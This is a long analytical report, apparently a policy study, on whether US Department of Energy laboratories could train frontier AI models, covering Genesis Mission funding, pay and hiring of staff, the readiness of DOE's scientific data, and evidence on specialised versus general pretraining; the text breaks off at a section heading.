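In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to the Genesis Mission (Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). The money comes from the budgets of the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies, and will go on research awards, datasets and facilities (Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). It is not a budget for a supercomputer on the scale of Solstice, though it sounds large enough to buy one. On the day of the announcement, Kratsios also told Congress that total federal research funding would fall in 2027.

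*The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, lists some of the funding. DOE was providing over $250 million for research awards. The Department of Defense expected to commit more than $200 million from its 2026 budget and $1.3 billion from its 2027 budget, which Congress had yet to pass. NASA estimated that it would contribute over $100 million across several years. These amounts total about $1.9 billion, most of it from the 2027 defence budget. Companies have separately promised contributions, largely computing time and access to models.

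Critics say that much of DOE's share isn't new either. The executive order that created the mission committed no money. In December 2025 the department announced $320 million in Genesis awards, and Lockwood accused it of having "recolored" existing funds. His list includes $79 million for SciDAC, a scientific computing programme that began in 2001, and $16 million for DIII-D, an even older fusion experiment. Together they make up 30 percent of the total. Zhang (2025), in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, also found a mix of new and previously planned work, including competitions DOE had opened in 2024.

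Some of the money was new, however. A July 2025 law gave DOE $150 million to prepare scientific data and develop AI models, and the chair of the House Science Committee said this money had paid for some of the December awards. Even if all of it went to those awards, it would cover less than half of the $320 million.

Lockwood's more serious charge is that, as he understands it, DOE took the $293 million it offered in March 2026 from its programme offices' research budgets, renamed it, and made researchers from those offices compete to get it back. He cites no document for this, but several nuclear and particle physicists also said they expected Genesis to squeeze their programmes, and the budget tables make his account plausible. The Office of Science had only $10 million more in 2026 than in 2025, so the money for any large new activity in its budget had to come from something else.

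Darío Gil, who directs the mission, has pushed back on reports that his office was diverting research funds, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 20 November 2026). Part of the dispute may be about what counts as diversion. A nuclear physicist who wins a Genesis award is still doing nuclear physics, so DOE can say that the money stays in research. But a physicist who has no use for AI in their work, or no company willing to join the proposal, has lost a source of funding. According to Lockwood's notes, proposals essentially had to include an industry partner.

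In April, Gil defended the proposed science cuts, arguing that AI makes research more efficient and that private capital is filling the gap (Semafor, *US top fusion CEO says Washington losing race to China*, 2026). Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under Biden, welcomed the $293 million but pointed out that the same president wanted to cut the NSF by 55 percent (Liu, *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, 2026). By November, Gil was telling Wilkinson that the mission was "limited by funding" and that he had no higher priority than Congress.

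DOE has so far spread its research money widely. The first round went to 278 projects, and the department added $159 million in October (Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). Most of the larger awards were to be worth between $6 million and $15 million over three years. A training run of 7 × 10^25 FLOP would take about 56 million H100-hours at 35 percent utilisation, or $110 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The biggest single award, $60 million for AI in nuclear energy, would pay for about half of such a run. The whole first round, at roughly $300 million, could have rented the processors for two, with money left for trial runs and staff.

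## Can the laboratories hire and keep the people?

A laboratory could rent the processors for a frontier-scale run for about $110 million, but it would still need people who know how to use them. Auditors have the best figures for the nuclear weapons sites, which fill most of their jobs and lose staff about as fast as the government does. But few AI specialists join a laboratory, and those who do can often double their pay by leaving. Federal rules leave some room for higher salaries, so the harder problem may be getting experienced people to work on one model full time.

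### Who sets the pay

Contractors' employees are not on the federal pay scale, but the Department of Energy (DOE) reimburses their pay and so has a say in it. The governing order is DOE's *Contractor Human Resource Management Programs* (2026), approved on 5 August 2026. Two days later, DOE announced a wider revision of laboratory rules in *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026).

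Under the order, a DOE contracting officer approves the design of each contractor's pay programme and any incentive plan. The officer also approves pay for the laboratory's top official and for key staff named in the contract. Ordinary machine-learning researchers would not normally be among them, so the laboratory can set their salaries within the approved programme. Each year the contractor reports to DOE what it spent on merit rises, promotions and variable pay, according to the Department of Energy's *Industrial Relations*.

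A 2013 law capped reimbursement at $487,000 per employee and tied the cap to national pay growth. The White House's *Contractor Compensation Cap for Contracts Awarded on or after June 24, 2014* (2024) gives a cap of $671,000 for 2025. The usual official notice for 2026 had not appeared, so the consultants Shire and Buchanan (2026) applied the same formula in *Government Contractor Compensation Cap for Calendar Year (CY) 2026* and got $695,000.

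The cap covers salary, bonuses and deferred pay together. A contractor may pay more, but must cover the excess from its own funds. An agency head can approve narrow exceptions for scientists and engineers with critical skills. UChicago Argonne has run Argonne since 1 October under a new five-year contract (Bennet, 2026, *Energy Department Signs Contract to Extend Management of Argonne National Laboratory*), and the cap should apply to it. Laboratories with contracts from before June 2014 may have different limits.

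A team of 50 people at the full $695,000 each would cost about $35 million a year, or 3 percent of the Office of Science's computing budget. DOE could afford that, but the contractor would have to show that the salaries were reasonable, and the team would earn more than most of the managers above it. In the Berkeley contract, the University of California's *Section J, Appendix A* requires the DOE officer who approves pay actions to consider how proposed salaries compare with those at lower levels. A laboratory that paid one group three times as much as its physicists would have trouble meeting that test, and the physicists would likely object.

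Approval can also be slow. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the weapons sites in its 2024 report *National Nuclear Security Administration*. Contractors there need approval from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) for changes in pay or benefits that raise the cost of the contract. Up to nine officials or offices, besides the human resources branch, may have to review a request. NNSA aimed to decide within 60 days but did not track whether it met that target. A company trying to hire the same person can make an offer within days.

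### How much more the companies pay

The advisory committee for DOE's computing programme reported in June 2023 that the pay gap with industry had grown significantly (Department of Energy, 2023). It put the gap in base pay "anecdotally" at under 50 percent and thought it unrealistic to expect the gap to close. Gary Grider, who works on supercomputing at Los Alamos, wrote in *From Leader to Fast Follower through the Barren Cloudy HPL Valley* (2025) that staff could double their compensation without leaving home, and that keeping the best of them might be impossible.

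The two estimates are compatible, because total compensation includes stock and bonuses while base pay does not. Neither comes from a survey, and Grider was describing supercomputing staff in general.

Job advertisements in California, which must include salary ranges, provide a rough check. In 2025, Berkeley and Livermore typically offered experienced machine-learning staff between $130,000 and $250,000, while Anthropic and OpenAI advertised research jobs at roughly $300,000 to well over $400,000. These figures exclude stock, which a laboratory cannot offer. OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, more than twice the most DOE would reimburse for one person's total pay. Stock can lose its value before employees sell it, but few engineers would turn it down for that reason.

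Companies offer a handful of people far more. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer replied that only a few senior recruits could expect packages of that size. A laboratory can't compete for those people. It has a better chance of hiring the engineers who make up most of a training team, if it is willing to pay near the cap.

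### Who leaves, and who never arrives

GAO found that contractors at the weapons sites, who then employed about 55,000 people, mostly met their staffing plans from 2018 to 2022. Departures rose sharply in 2021 and 2022, as they did across the country, but the rates were substantially lower than in industry. These averages include factory workers and guards, so they are weak evidence about AI researchers. Exit surveys or records of how long particular jobs stayed vacant might have helped, but NNSA did not collect either.

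In July 2026, GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026) reported that the NNSA had gathered initial estimates of its scientific staffing needs for the next 20 years but had not fully assessed the cost of meeting them.

Los Alamos hired 2,500 people in 2023, about three times its normal number, and its director, Thom Mason, said departures had returned to their historical rate, according to AIP. But James Peery, then director of Sandia, said in ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2024) that although pay was getting closer to market rates, people were still "disproportionately leaving between three and seven years" after joining. By then, the laboratory has paid to train them and has often waited for their security clearances.

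Recruitment looks worse than retention. The Department of Energy's advisory committee cited a 2021 survey of recent computing PhD graduates in North America. Of the 298 who specialised in AI or machine learning, two went to a government laboratory or agency. Of the 21 who specialised in supercomputing, a field the laboratories are famous for, four did.

Pay explains only part of the staffing problem. The Federation of American Scientists interviewed people about recruitment at the laboratories and heard that students often did not know which jobs and internships were available. Better advertising would be a cheap way to bring in new graduates, but a large training run also needs people who have done one before.

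Unsteady funding has made it harder to keep staff. Six months before the Exascale Computing Project was due to end in December 2023, DOE had no plan to pay the people working on it afterward. The committee feared a "significant and irreparable" loss of talent. Industry wanted their skills because engineers who can keep a simulation running on thousands of GPUs already know part of what language-model training requires.

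Recent staff cuts at the laboratories have been smaller than the headlines suggested. Sandia cut about 400 jobs in fiscal year 2025, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Sandia lab director says earlier layoffs make further job losses unlikely* (2025). According to the Albuquerque Journal, Sandia had grown from 15,533 workers to 16,915 in the previous two years, so the cuts reversed less than a third of that growth. Sandia's director said in KANW's *Sandia Labs director* (2025) that the cuts mainly affected administrative and planning work. In July 2026 Brookhaven laid off about 20 people and kept about 2,950. *Brookhaven National Laboratory lays off about 20 workers* (MacGowan, 2026) attributes the layoffs partly to the closure of the laboratory's collider.

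Staff losses were greater on the federal side. *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports, based on a GAO review, that NNSA has lost more employees than it gained in its recent hiring. Those employees supervise the contractors and don't train models, but some review pay requests, so the losses could further delay approvals that are already slow.

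### Papers, passports and part-time work

A laboratory that matched company pay would still have to change how it judges its staff. Lockwood points out that many DOE researchers advance by publishing papers and winning grants, while AI engineers in industry advance by contributing to products that people use. He adds that industry has many more engineers per manager.

Training a large model involves a lot of work that nobody would publish. The AuroraGPT team's faster data index probably helped the project more than another conference paper would have, but a promotion committee might value the paper more. A training run that takes months produces one paper with a long list of authors, which does little for a young scientist who needs a first-author paper.

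Experience is even scarcer, because only a few organisations have run a training job on 100,000 GPUs and much of what their engineers know is unpublished, such as which early signs of trouble they can safely ignore. A laboratory can learn some of this from smaller runs, as Argonne has. The quickest way to get the rest is to hire people who already have it, but they have the best offers elsewhere.

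At the weapons laboratories, anyone who works with weapons design information needs a clearance similar to Top Secret, which only US citizens can get. This limits hiring because many AI researchers in the United States come from abroad. The open science laboratories can employ foreign researchers, but political pressure against doing so is growing. ExchangeMonitor's *Lawmakers overseeing DOE labs cite security concerns with mass firings* reports that senators held a hearing on the risks of employing people from "countries of risk". By contrast, DOE's own advisers had proposed $5 million over five years for each top computer scientist whom DOE attracted from overseas.

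Hybrid work is hard to arrange in classified programmes, and Kim Budil, Livermore's director, told ExchangeMonitor that the laboratory was still "grappling with" it. Livermore is also an expensive place to live.

Laboratories also divide people's time among projects. In fiscal year 2022 the Exascale Computing Project paid for the equivalent of 424 full-time staff at the laboratories, spread over more than 1,190 people, so on average each gave it less than two days a week. This works for a collection of scientific codes that separate groups can improve at their own pace, but it is poorly suited to a training run, because hardware on a large cluster fails so often that someone has to be responsible for the run day and night.

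### How many people a model takes

Argonne National Laboratory's overview of AuroraGPT gives no headcount for the project's eight working groups. Author lists offer a crude comparison with other projects, because they include both people who contributed for a week and people who did little else for a year, and some also include data labellers and business staff.

| Model | People | Training computation (FLOP) |
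|---|---|---|
| AuroraGPT-7B (Argonne) | Eight groups, size not given | 8.4 × 10^22 |
| Mula-7B-A1B (Intel, 2026) | 4 authors | 3.1 × 10^22 |
| OLMo 2 32B (Allen Institute for AI, 2025) | About 40 authors | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) | About 200 names | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | Over 500 names | 3.8 × 10^25 |

Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 credits more than 3,000 people, but that covers a family of products rather than one training run.

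The smaller teams are the best evidence that a laboratory could do this. The Allen Institute, a nonprofit, produced an open model with about 40 authors and 14 times the computation of AuroraGPT-7B. DeepSeek, with about 200 people, produced a model that matched the best open-weight models of its time. The Exascale Computing Project had more than twice that many full-time equivalents, so DOE has organised enough people before, though with different skills.

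None of these runs would count as frontier-scale today, when the threshold is roughly 7 × 10^25 FLOP. The larger lists also suggest that more ambitious models need more staff, because data, post-training and safety testing each need specialists. A laboratory with 200 good people might hope to match open-weight models, but matching the best company models would probably take several times as many.

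### What the laboratories can offer instead

Laboratories do have some advantages as employers. The Department of Energy's advisers mentioned intellectual freedom, pensions, and the sense of purpose that many younger researchers look for. A laboratory scientist can also use X-ray sources, reactors and supercomputers that no start-up owns. Far more people apply for university posts than get them, so the advisers suggested that laboratories ask universities to refer good candidates the universities couldn't hire.

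Some of these attractions have weakened. A pension is worth little to someone who leaves after five years. The same committee found that laboratory careers had lost prestige and autonomy, partly because funding was unstable. Companies also became more flexible about remote work than the laboratories did.

In his notes on government AI, Lockwood calls work-life balance "a bad motivator", since the most driven people will overwork wherever they are. He suggests that laboratories either use sabbaticals and joint appointments to make the jobs more attractive, or accept constant turnover and plan for it, as they already do with postdoctoral researchers who prepare codes for new supercomputers.

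Planned turnover could work for a single model. Someone who stays for three years has time to help design it, train it and write down what went wrong. Planned turnover would work less well for a programme that has to produce a better model every year, because each new group would need to learn what the last one knew.

Joint appointments might bring in the missing experience. An engineer could spend part of the week at a laboratory while a company paid the rest of the salary, which would narrow the pay gap without changing the cap. The committee expected this to suit only a few people and warned about conflicts of interest. The conflict would be severe if the laboratory's model competed with the company's, and much milder if the laboratory were adapting the company's model for science.

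### What the Genesis Mission has done about staff

On 16 January 2026, DOE issued a request for information about "mobilizing talent" for the Genesis Mission, with replies due by 4 March. According to MeriTalk, the department wanted to train 100,000 American scientists and engineers in AI over the next decade. Boise State University's *Request for Information* (2026) describes the plan as a training pipeline that starts with undergraduates. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, urged the department in its response, *Mobilizing Talent for the Genesis Mission*, to start earlier, with gifted children in elementary school.

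Graham reported that in October DOE announced $96 million for early-career researchers and a new graduate fellowship. The early-career awards are an established programme, and those to laboratory researchers have historically averaged $2.5 million over five years. At that average, $96 million would pay for about 38 awards, or more if many went to universities, where awards are smaller. Recipients need not work on AI.

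The target of 100,000 mostly covers scientists who can use AI in their own fields. That may well be the better investment for American science, but it would do little to help a laboratory train a large model in 2027. Such a laboratory would need perhaps 200 people, many of them experienced, and neither the fellowship nor the awards would bring in engineers from AI companies. The stated aim of the August pay order is to give contractors flexibility to attract skilled staff, but the order leaves the main approvals with DOE.

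### How far coding agents could help

AI agents that write and test code could reduce the number of people a laboratory needs. Much of the work on Frontier and Aurora was converting software written for Nvidia's chips, finding bugs and preparing data. Agents are good at tasks like these because a computer can check the result. If a team of 200 spent half its time on code and agents took over four-fifths of that work, the same project would need 120 people.

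Agents could also watch a run overnight and restart it after a failure, which would ease the problem of part-time staff. They would help less when a run starts to go wrong for unclear reasons after three weeks and someone has to decide whether to continue or return to an earlier checkpoint. A company's engineers and agents can consult detailed records of earlier runs, while a laboratory would have only its own much smaller runs and whatever others had published. It would therefore still need a core of experienced people, who are the hardest to recruit.

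Rival companies use the same agents, or better ones they have not released. Agents make it easier for a laboratory to train a model of a given quality, but they also help the companies raise the standard the laboratory has to meet. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to develop competing ones, so a laboratory building a competing general-purpose model would need their permission or an open-weight agent. On a classified network, it would have to install the agent locally and have its own staff maintain it.

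## Does the department's scientific data give it an advantage?

Companies can outbid a laboratory for processors and engineers, but some of the Department of Energy's (DOE) data comes from instruments and weapons programmes that no company has. The National Academies committee counted unique scientific data among DOE's five strategic advantages. The data is most useful for models of physical systems such as plasmas and materials. It helps much less with a general language model, because DOE's text is a tiny fraction of the training data and much of that text is already public.

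### What the department holds

DOE's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI) keeps an archive of 4 million records dating back to the 1940s, including papers, technical reports, theses and patents. The technical reports often give more experimental detail than journal articles, so a language model could learn from them how scientists carried out a procedure. According to OSTI's *FAQs*, anyone may read, download and analyse the available material, but other uses may need permission from the authors or publishers. Many records have no full text, sometimes because nobody has digitised the document. DOE staff can also apply to read reports with restricted access.

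The OSTI archive is a small source of training text. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (Radha, Meyerhofer et al., 2026) reports extracting about 17 billion tokens from 1.3 million scientific documents, an average of 13,000 tokens each. If every OSTI record had a full text of that length, the archive would hold 52 billion tokens, and Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 300 times as many.

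Measurements take up far more space. At full speed, the X-ray laser at the SLAC laboratory will fire up to a million pulses and produce up to 40 terabytes of data per second, according to Anderson (2026), in *SLAC’s premier facilities and record-setting datasets fuel DOE Genesis Mission*. The data is mostly detector images, which are of little use without a record of the sample and the settings. Visiting scientists run many of the experiments at DOE's light sources and usually analyse the results before sharing them. Companies that pay the full cost can keep their results private. A model trained on such data could learn to work out a material's structure from the way it scatters X-rays, or to adjust the beam during an experiment.

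Simulations produce large grids of numbers, such as the temperature and pressure at each point in a plasma at each moment. Surrogate models are trained on this data. The team that ran the simulation usually controls the files, though DOE publishes some collections, including climate simulations.

Laboratory notebooks, operators' logs and failed experiments are the least organised part of the data. Researchers seldom publish failures, so a model trained only on papers learns from a misleadingly high share of successes. In 2016 a team led from Haverford College trained a model on nearly 4,000 chemical reactions from its notebooks, many of them failures. The model's recommendations for making new crystals worked 89 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the chemists' own choices. DOE must have many times more records of this kind, but they are scattered among research groups. National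 Academies committee members warned that the hard drives of retiring staff may hold data and code that would take a lot of time and money to reproduce.

The classified weapons records are the hardest for anyone else to replace. They include designs, manufacturing records, and measurements from the 1,054 nuclear tests that the United States carried out from 1945 to 1992. Only people with the right clearance and a need for the information can see them. A model could learn from the test results where the weapons codes go wrong, but about a thousand tests of many different designs are very few examples for machine learning. Many of the older records also haven't been digitised. IFP, a think tank, lists digitising them among the Genesis Mission's 26 official challenges.

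### Why petabytes are a poor measure

Thompson (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of US Science Datasets*, estimated that 30 datasets likely to be part of the Genesis Mission contain about 3.6 exabytes of data. Thompson converted this to 909 quadrillion tokens, or 14,000 times the estimated training data of OpenAI's GPT-5.

The conversion assumes four bytes per token, which is about right for English text. Thompson acknowledges that scientific data doesn't convert this way and says the single rate keeps the figures round and easy to compare. But the rate produces implausible token counts. The Materials Project, a public database at Berkeley, covers about 150,000 materials and takes up half a petabyte by Thompson's estimate. At four bytes per token, that is more than 800 million tokens for each material, though the positions of its atoms and a few dozen calculated properties would fit in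 a few thousand tokens.

Some of the entries are also doubtful. Two of them make up nearly half of the total. One is 1,000 petabytes of nuclear stockpile data, which outsiders can't check. The other is 700 petabytes of logs from Oak Ridge's supercomputers, which might help engineers run a computer but contain little physics. Thompson gives 60 petabytes for the Rubin Observatory's sky survey, but Anderson expects 30, and only after ten years of observations.

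Simulation output contains little information for its size. A code calculates each step from the one before it, so in principle anyone with the code and the starting conditions can regenerate the whole output. Neighbouring points and successive moments also tend to have nearly the same values. One cosmology simulation on Frontier produced more than 100 petabytes, which Thompson counts as 25 quadrillion tokens, but it describes a single simulated universe. A surrogate can still learn a great deal from simulations, because it needs to see how the results change with the inputs. For that purpose, a thousand small runs with different inputs may be more useful than one enormous run.

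Measurements contain facts that nobody could have calculated, but the volume of data depends on how much the laboratory chooses to keep. Thompson attributes 300 petabytes to SLAC's X-ray laser. The laser would produce that much in about two hours at its top rate, so SLAC has to discard nearly all of its data. A better filter would make the archive smaller and more useful.

No one could train a model on all of this data. A model with 50 billion active parameters would need about 2.7 × 10^29 FLOP to process 909 quadrillion tokens, or about 110 years on Solstice at 35 percent utilisation.

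### What makes data "AI-ready"

Data is AI-ready when training software can read it at full speed without anyone fixing it first. *Data Readiness for Scientific AI at Scale* (Brewer, Widener and colleagues at Oak Ridge, 2025) divides data preparation into five levels: raw, cleaned, labelled, feature-engineered and fully AI-ready. Feature engineering means calculating the quantities that a model is likely to need. At the top level, software automatically prepares the data, splits it into training and test sets, and divides it into many small files so that thousands of processors can read it at once.

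Preparing scientific data for training can take a lot of work. At DIII-D, DOE's fusion experiment in San Diego, for example, each pulse of plasma, called a shot, leaves records from many sensors that sample at different rates. Engineers have to extract the records for each shot, line them up in time, cut them into windows of equal length, calculate useful quantities from the voltages and currents, and put different shots on a common scale. Someone who understands the machine has to make many of these choices, because a strange reading may come from a broken sensor or mark the start of a disruption, in which the plasma suddenly collapses.

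Brewer and colleagues cite a 2019 DOE workshop where fusion scientists estimated that they spent more than 70 percent of their time preparing data. The estimate is old and informal, but it's easy to believe, because formats were inconsistent, labels were missing, and nobody had recorded where some of the data came from.

The National Academies committee found similar problems throughout the department. Specialised knowledge is split between separate laboratories and programmes, and sometimes only one scientist understands a particular weapon component. Most of DOE's valuable datasets developed ad hoc, with different file formats and different rules for what to keep, which makes them hard to process in bulk. The committee recommended large data facilities, both classified and unclassified, that would serve researchers much as the supercomputing centres do.

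The Genesis Mission has started on this. Its American Science Cloud is meant to connect the laboratories' data and computers, and Fermilab (2026) is contributing petabytes of storage. Berkeley Lab has "data detectives" who find and describe datasets in biology, materials and energy, and its programmers are building AI agents that assess raw data and convert it into a form ready for training. Agents could make conversion much cheaper, but they can't recover details that nobody recorded, such as the temperature of a sample.

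Little of the data was ready when DOE first needed it. The Department of Energy (2026) asked universities, companies and laboratories to offer text, code and other pretraining material by 14 August 2026 for Genesis-Science-1, the open model that Arcee AI is building. Selected contributors had until 28 August to deliver. Two weeks is too short to make a new dataset, so they could send only finished ones, though DOE expected to hold further rounds every three months.

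### Does specialised pretraining beat a larger general model?

A laboratory can specialise a language model in two ways. It can pretrain a new one mainly on scientific text, which lets it design the token vocabulary around scientific terms. Or it can continue pretraining a general model on scientific text, which *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) describes as the typical recipe. General text teaches the grammar and ordinary reasoning that every field needs.

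Lockwood argued in 2024 that neither method would let DOE catch up. He accepted that a specialised model can beat a general model of the same size. But he thought that a larger general model would beat both, and he based this on scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's error from its size and training data. Researchers at DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022:

prediction error ≈ 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

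N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The first number is the part of the error that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. With Llama 3.1's 15.6 trillion tokens, the last term is about 0.08. With 52 billion tokens, the most that OSTI's archive might hold, it is 0.41, and adding parameters would not reduce it. The constants come from general text, so they can't predict how well a model would answer questions about fusion. But the larger error term shows why a laboratory would be unwise to pretrain a large language model on DOE's documents alone.

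The formula treats all tokens as equally useful, which is the weak point in Lockwood's argument. A specialised model might still perform better if it learned something from its data that the general model had never seen.

Bloomberg, the financial data company, tested the value of specialized data in 2023. It had a private archive built up over four decades, and it pretrained BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters, on 363 billion tokens of financial text and a similar amount of general text. On a test that involves calculations from company accounts, BloombergGPT scored 43 percent, compared with 36 percent for BLOOM, an open general model more than three times its size. But later that year, other researchers gave the same test to OpenAI's GPT-4, which scored 76 percent without any special training in finance. GPT-4 was also better at judging the sentiment of financial news, though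 BloombergGPT kept a small lead at picking out names in financial documents.

The comparison was unequal, since outside estimates suggest that OpenAI used roughly 100 times as much computation as Bloomberg. But a laboratory would face the same kind of disadvantage. Bloomberg's archive was also much larger than DOE's, and much of it was unavailable to competitors.

Meta's Galactica is a similar case from science, with more encouraging initial results. *Large Language Models for History, Philosophy, and Sociology of Science* (2025) lists it among the models pretrained from scratch on scientific data. Galactica, released in 2022 with 120 billion parameters, solved 20.4 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems, while Google's PaLM, a general model with 540 billion parameters, solved 8.8 percent. So a specialised model can beat a much larger general one. But the best of the three results,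 33.6 percent, came from Minerva, which Google had already built by continuing PaLM's pretraining on mathematical and scientific text.

More recent studies mostly support Lockwood, with exceptions for narrow tasks. *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested whether models could tell how two sentences from scientific papers relate to each other. SciBERT, a small model pretrained on papers, clearly beat BERT, which has the same design but was pretrained on general text. However, RoBERTa, which had much more training on general text, also beat BERT by a wide margin. Small models fine-tuned for the task did better than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had only instructions and a few examples. Those two models are now old, but a laboratory sorting millions of documents may still prefer a small model that does one job cheaply.

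The amount of data in a field matters too. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), researchers trained four models, each on data from a single field, and a fifth on all the data together. The biology model, which had the most data, beat the pooled model in biology. The chemistry and medicine models had much less data and didn't consistently beat the pooled model in their fields. Many DOE specialities are far smaller than chemistry, so models for them would probably gain more from training on several fields together.

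Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, gave 28 models 1,116 questions about experimental evidence such as spectra and microscope images. The 24 general models averaged 37.3 percent and the four science-specialised models averaged 25.0 percent. The best general model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9 percent, and the best specialised model scored 29.0 percent. A scientist choosing among these models would therefore have little reason to pick a specialised one. The gap doesn't prove that specialisation is useless, because the researchers did not control for size or training and work mainly at Alibaba, which sells general models.

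Radha and colleagues, from Los Alamos and Nvidia, ran the test closest to DOE's situation. They took an open-weight model with 49 billion parameters and continued its pretraining on the 17 billion tokens mentioned earlier. Those tokens came partly from OSTI's archive and were all about inertial confinement fusion, the method of igniting fuel by compressing it with lasers. By the rule of six, this pretraining took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, a seventeenth of what Argonne used for AuroraGPT-7B. The team then fine-tuned the model on about a million questions and answers, 180,000 of them about fusion, and called the result Prospero.

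Fusion researchers wrote 250 test questions, nearly all of which required a written answer, a calculation or a derivation. Each of 22 models attempted every question three times without internet access, and three language models graded the anonymized answers. An answer with a serious physics error could score at most 40 percent, even if its final number was right.

Prospero scored 10.7 percentage points higher than the Nvidia model it was based on, and it improved on every type of question. The strongest general models still scored highest, although they also made serious errors, particularly in calculations. Nvidia would have liked a better result, which makes this finding more credible.

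The team also tried retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the question. This helped a smaller model but made no statistically significant difference to one of the strongest, probably because the strong model had already learned most of the useful information in the published literature. Radha and colleagues recommend that laboratories measure how well existing models answer scientific questions, and how much retrieval improves the answers, before spending much on specialisation.

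The study doesn't separate the effect of further pretraining from that of fine-tuning, so the fusion documents may have contributed little to the improvement. Those documents also came from public collections, so the study is weak evidence about notebooks and other records that companies have never had. Such records might well give a laboratory's model an advantage on questions about particular machines or procedures. At least one result favours specialised models, since the astronomy model trained partly on Frontier matched GPT-4o with only 8 billion parameters. But GPT-4o is long out of date, and a specialised model has to be trained again each time the general models improve.

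### AlphaFold and other models of physical systems

The evidence that specialised data helps is much stronger when the data isn't text. Lockwood himself says DOE's datasets are its strongest assets for building small scientific models.

The standard example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure. A protein is a chain of amino acids whose folded shape largely determines what it does. Brookhaven, a DOE laboratory, began collecting measured shapes in 1971 in what became the Protein Data Bank. By 2020 researchers around the world had contributed about 170,000 structures, many of them measured at DOE's light sources.

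AlphaFold 2 compares a protein's sequence with related sequences from other species. Amino acids that tend to change together during evolution are often in contact in the folded protein. The model uses such clues to predict the position of every atom. During training, the software compared each prediction with the measured structure and adjusted the model's parameters to reduce the difference. In a blind contest in 2020, most of the model's predictions were close to experimental accuracy. Two of its developers later shared a Nobel Prize.

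The model had only about 93 million parameters, and training took about 11 days on 128 processor cores. The data was far more expensive to produce. Determining a protein structure is usually said to cost about $100,000, so the collection represents some $17 billion of work. The data was also unusually well suited to machine learning. Each entry pairs a protein's sequence with its measured structure in a standard format, and journals had for years required researchers to deposit their structures. Text could not have replaced this data, because papers seldom list the position of every atom.

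DOE has few datasets as good as this, but fusion may provide some. Anderson reports that SLAC researchers and their partners recently showed that a model could predict instability in the plasma of a tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion reactor, early enough to correct it. Companies can't download the records they would need to build a similar model, because access to data from fusion experiments is often restricted.

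In other fields DOE's advantage is smaller than it looks. Argonne's AERIS, the laboratories' best weather model, was trained on a historical weather record that a European forecasting centre produced and offers for free. In materials science, Meta calculated the properties of more than 100 million structures and released the results as Open Materials 2024, which Oak Ridge's researchers now cite as a leading dataset. A company with enough processors can generate its own simulation data, but it can't easily build a light source or repeat a nuclear test. DOE's measurements should therefore keep their value longer than its simulations.

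A model trained on good data can still be unreliable. Scientists want a model trained on one set of conditions to work under others, such as a different reactor or a higher temperature. The National Academies committee called this ability "largely aspirational in practice" and noted that performance can fall even when researchers change only the grid used to represent a problem. A surrogate model also reproduces the errors of the simulation it was trained on, so researchers need measurements to correct them.

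### Does DOE have to train the model itself?

AlphaFold suggests that the department's scientific data does not give it an advantage. A government laboratory started the collection of protein structures used to train AlphaFold, scientists in many countries added to it, and a company trained the model. Because the data was public, academic groups could build competing models. The laboratory lost nothing by sharing the data.

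DOE officials have mostly taken the same view. In *Under Secretary Gil’s Letter to the Community*, Gil promised that the Genesis Mission would create the world's largest and best scientific datasets for training AI, and called partnerships with companies "our only path to success." In June 2025, Los Alamos director Thom Mason listed data among the laboratories' contributions to such partnerships (*Public-private partnerships need more ‘efficiency,’ Energy official says*). For Genesis-Science-1, the laboratories supply material that has passed a release review, potentially including run logs and records of failed runs, and Arcee AI trains the model, according to the company's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026).

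IFP also considers the department's datasets a clear strength. It advises DOE to think carefully about what any new model would add, since industry has led in building scientific models. But it accepts that open weights or the chance to train scientists could justify a new model.

The main risk for DOE is sharing its data on bad terms. Thompson points out that it is odd for the government to control the valuable data while private companies own the models they train on it. A company can delete its copy of the data after training but can't easily remove what its model has learned, so DOE has to settle the terms beforehand. It could ask for open weights, as it has with Arcee, or for cheap access to the finished model. It would get a worse deal for data it had already published, though publication might do more for science.

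Some data can't go to an outside company. Weapons records have to stay on classified networks, where cleared staff could use them to fine-tune a model that someone else had pretrained. SLAC's X-ray laser will produce data too fast to store, let alone send to a company. The models that select which measurements to keep must therefore run beside the detector, and the people who operate the machine are best placed to train them. These models have to be small to work at that speed, so a laboratory can train them without a frontier-scale computer.

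## What have public supercomputers in other countries produced?

No DOE laboratory has publicly attempted a language-model run near the limits of its machines, so the closest evidence comes from abroad. Groups in France, Japan, Switzerland and the European Union have trained general language models with public money, and all but the Japanese used public supercomputers. All of them finished their runs, but their models have mostly trailed the best open-weight models available at the time by a year or more. Data and post-training seem to explain more of that lag than the computers do.

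### BLOOM on Jean Zay

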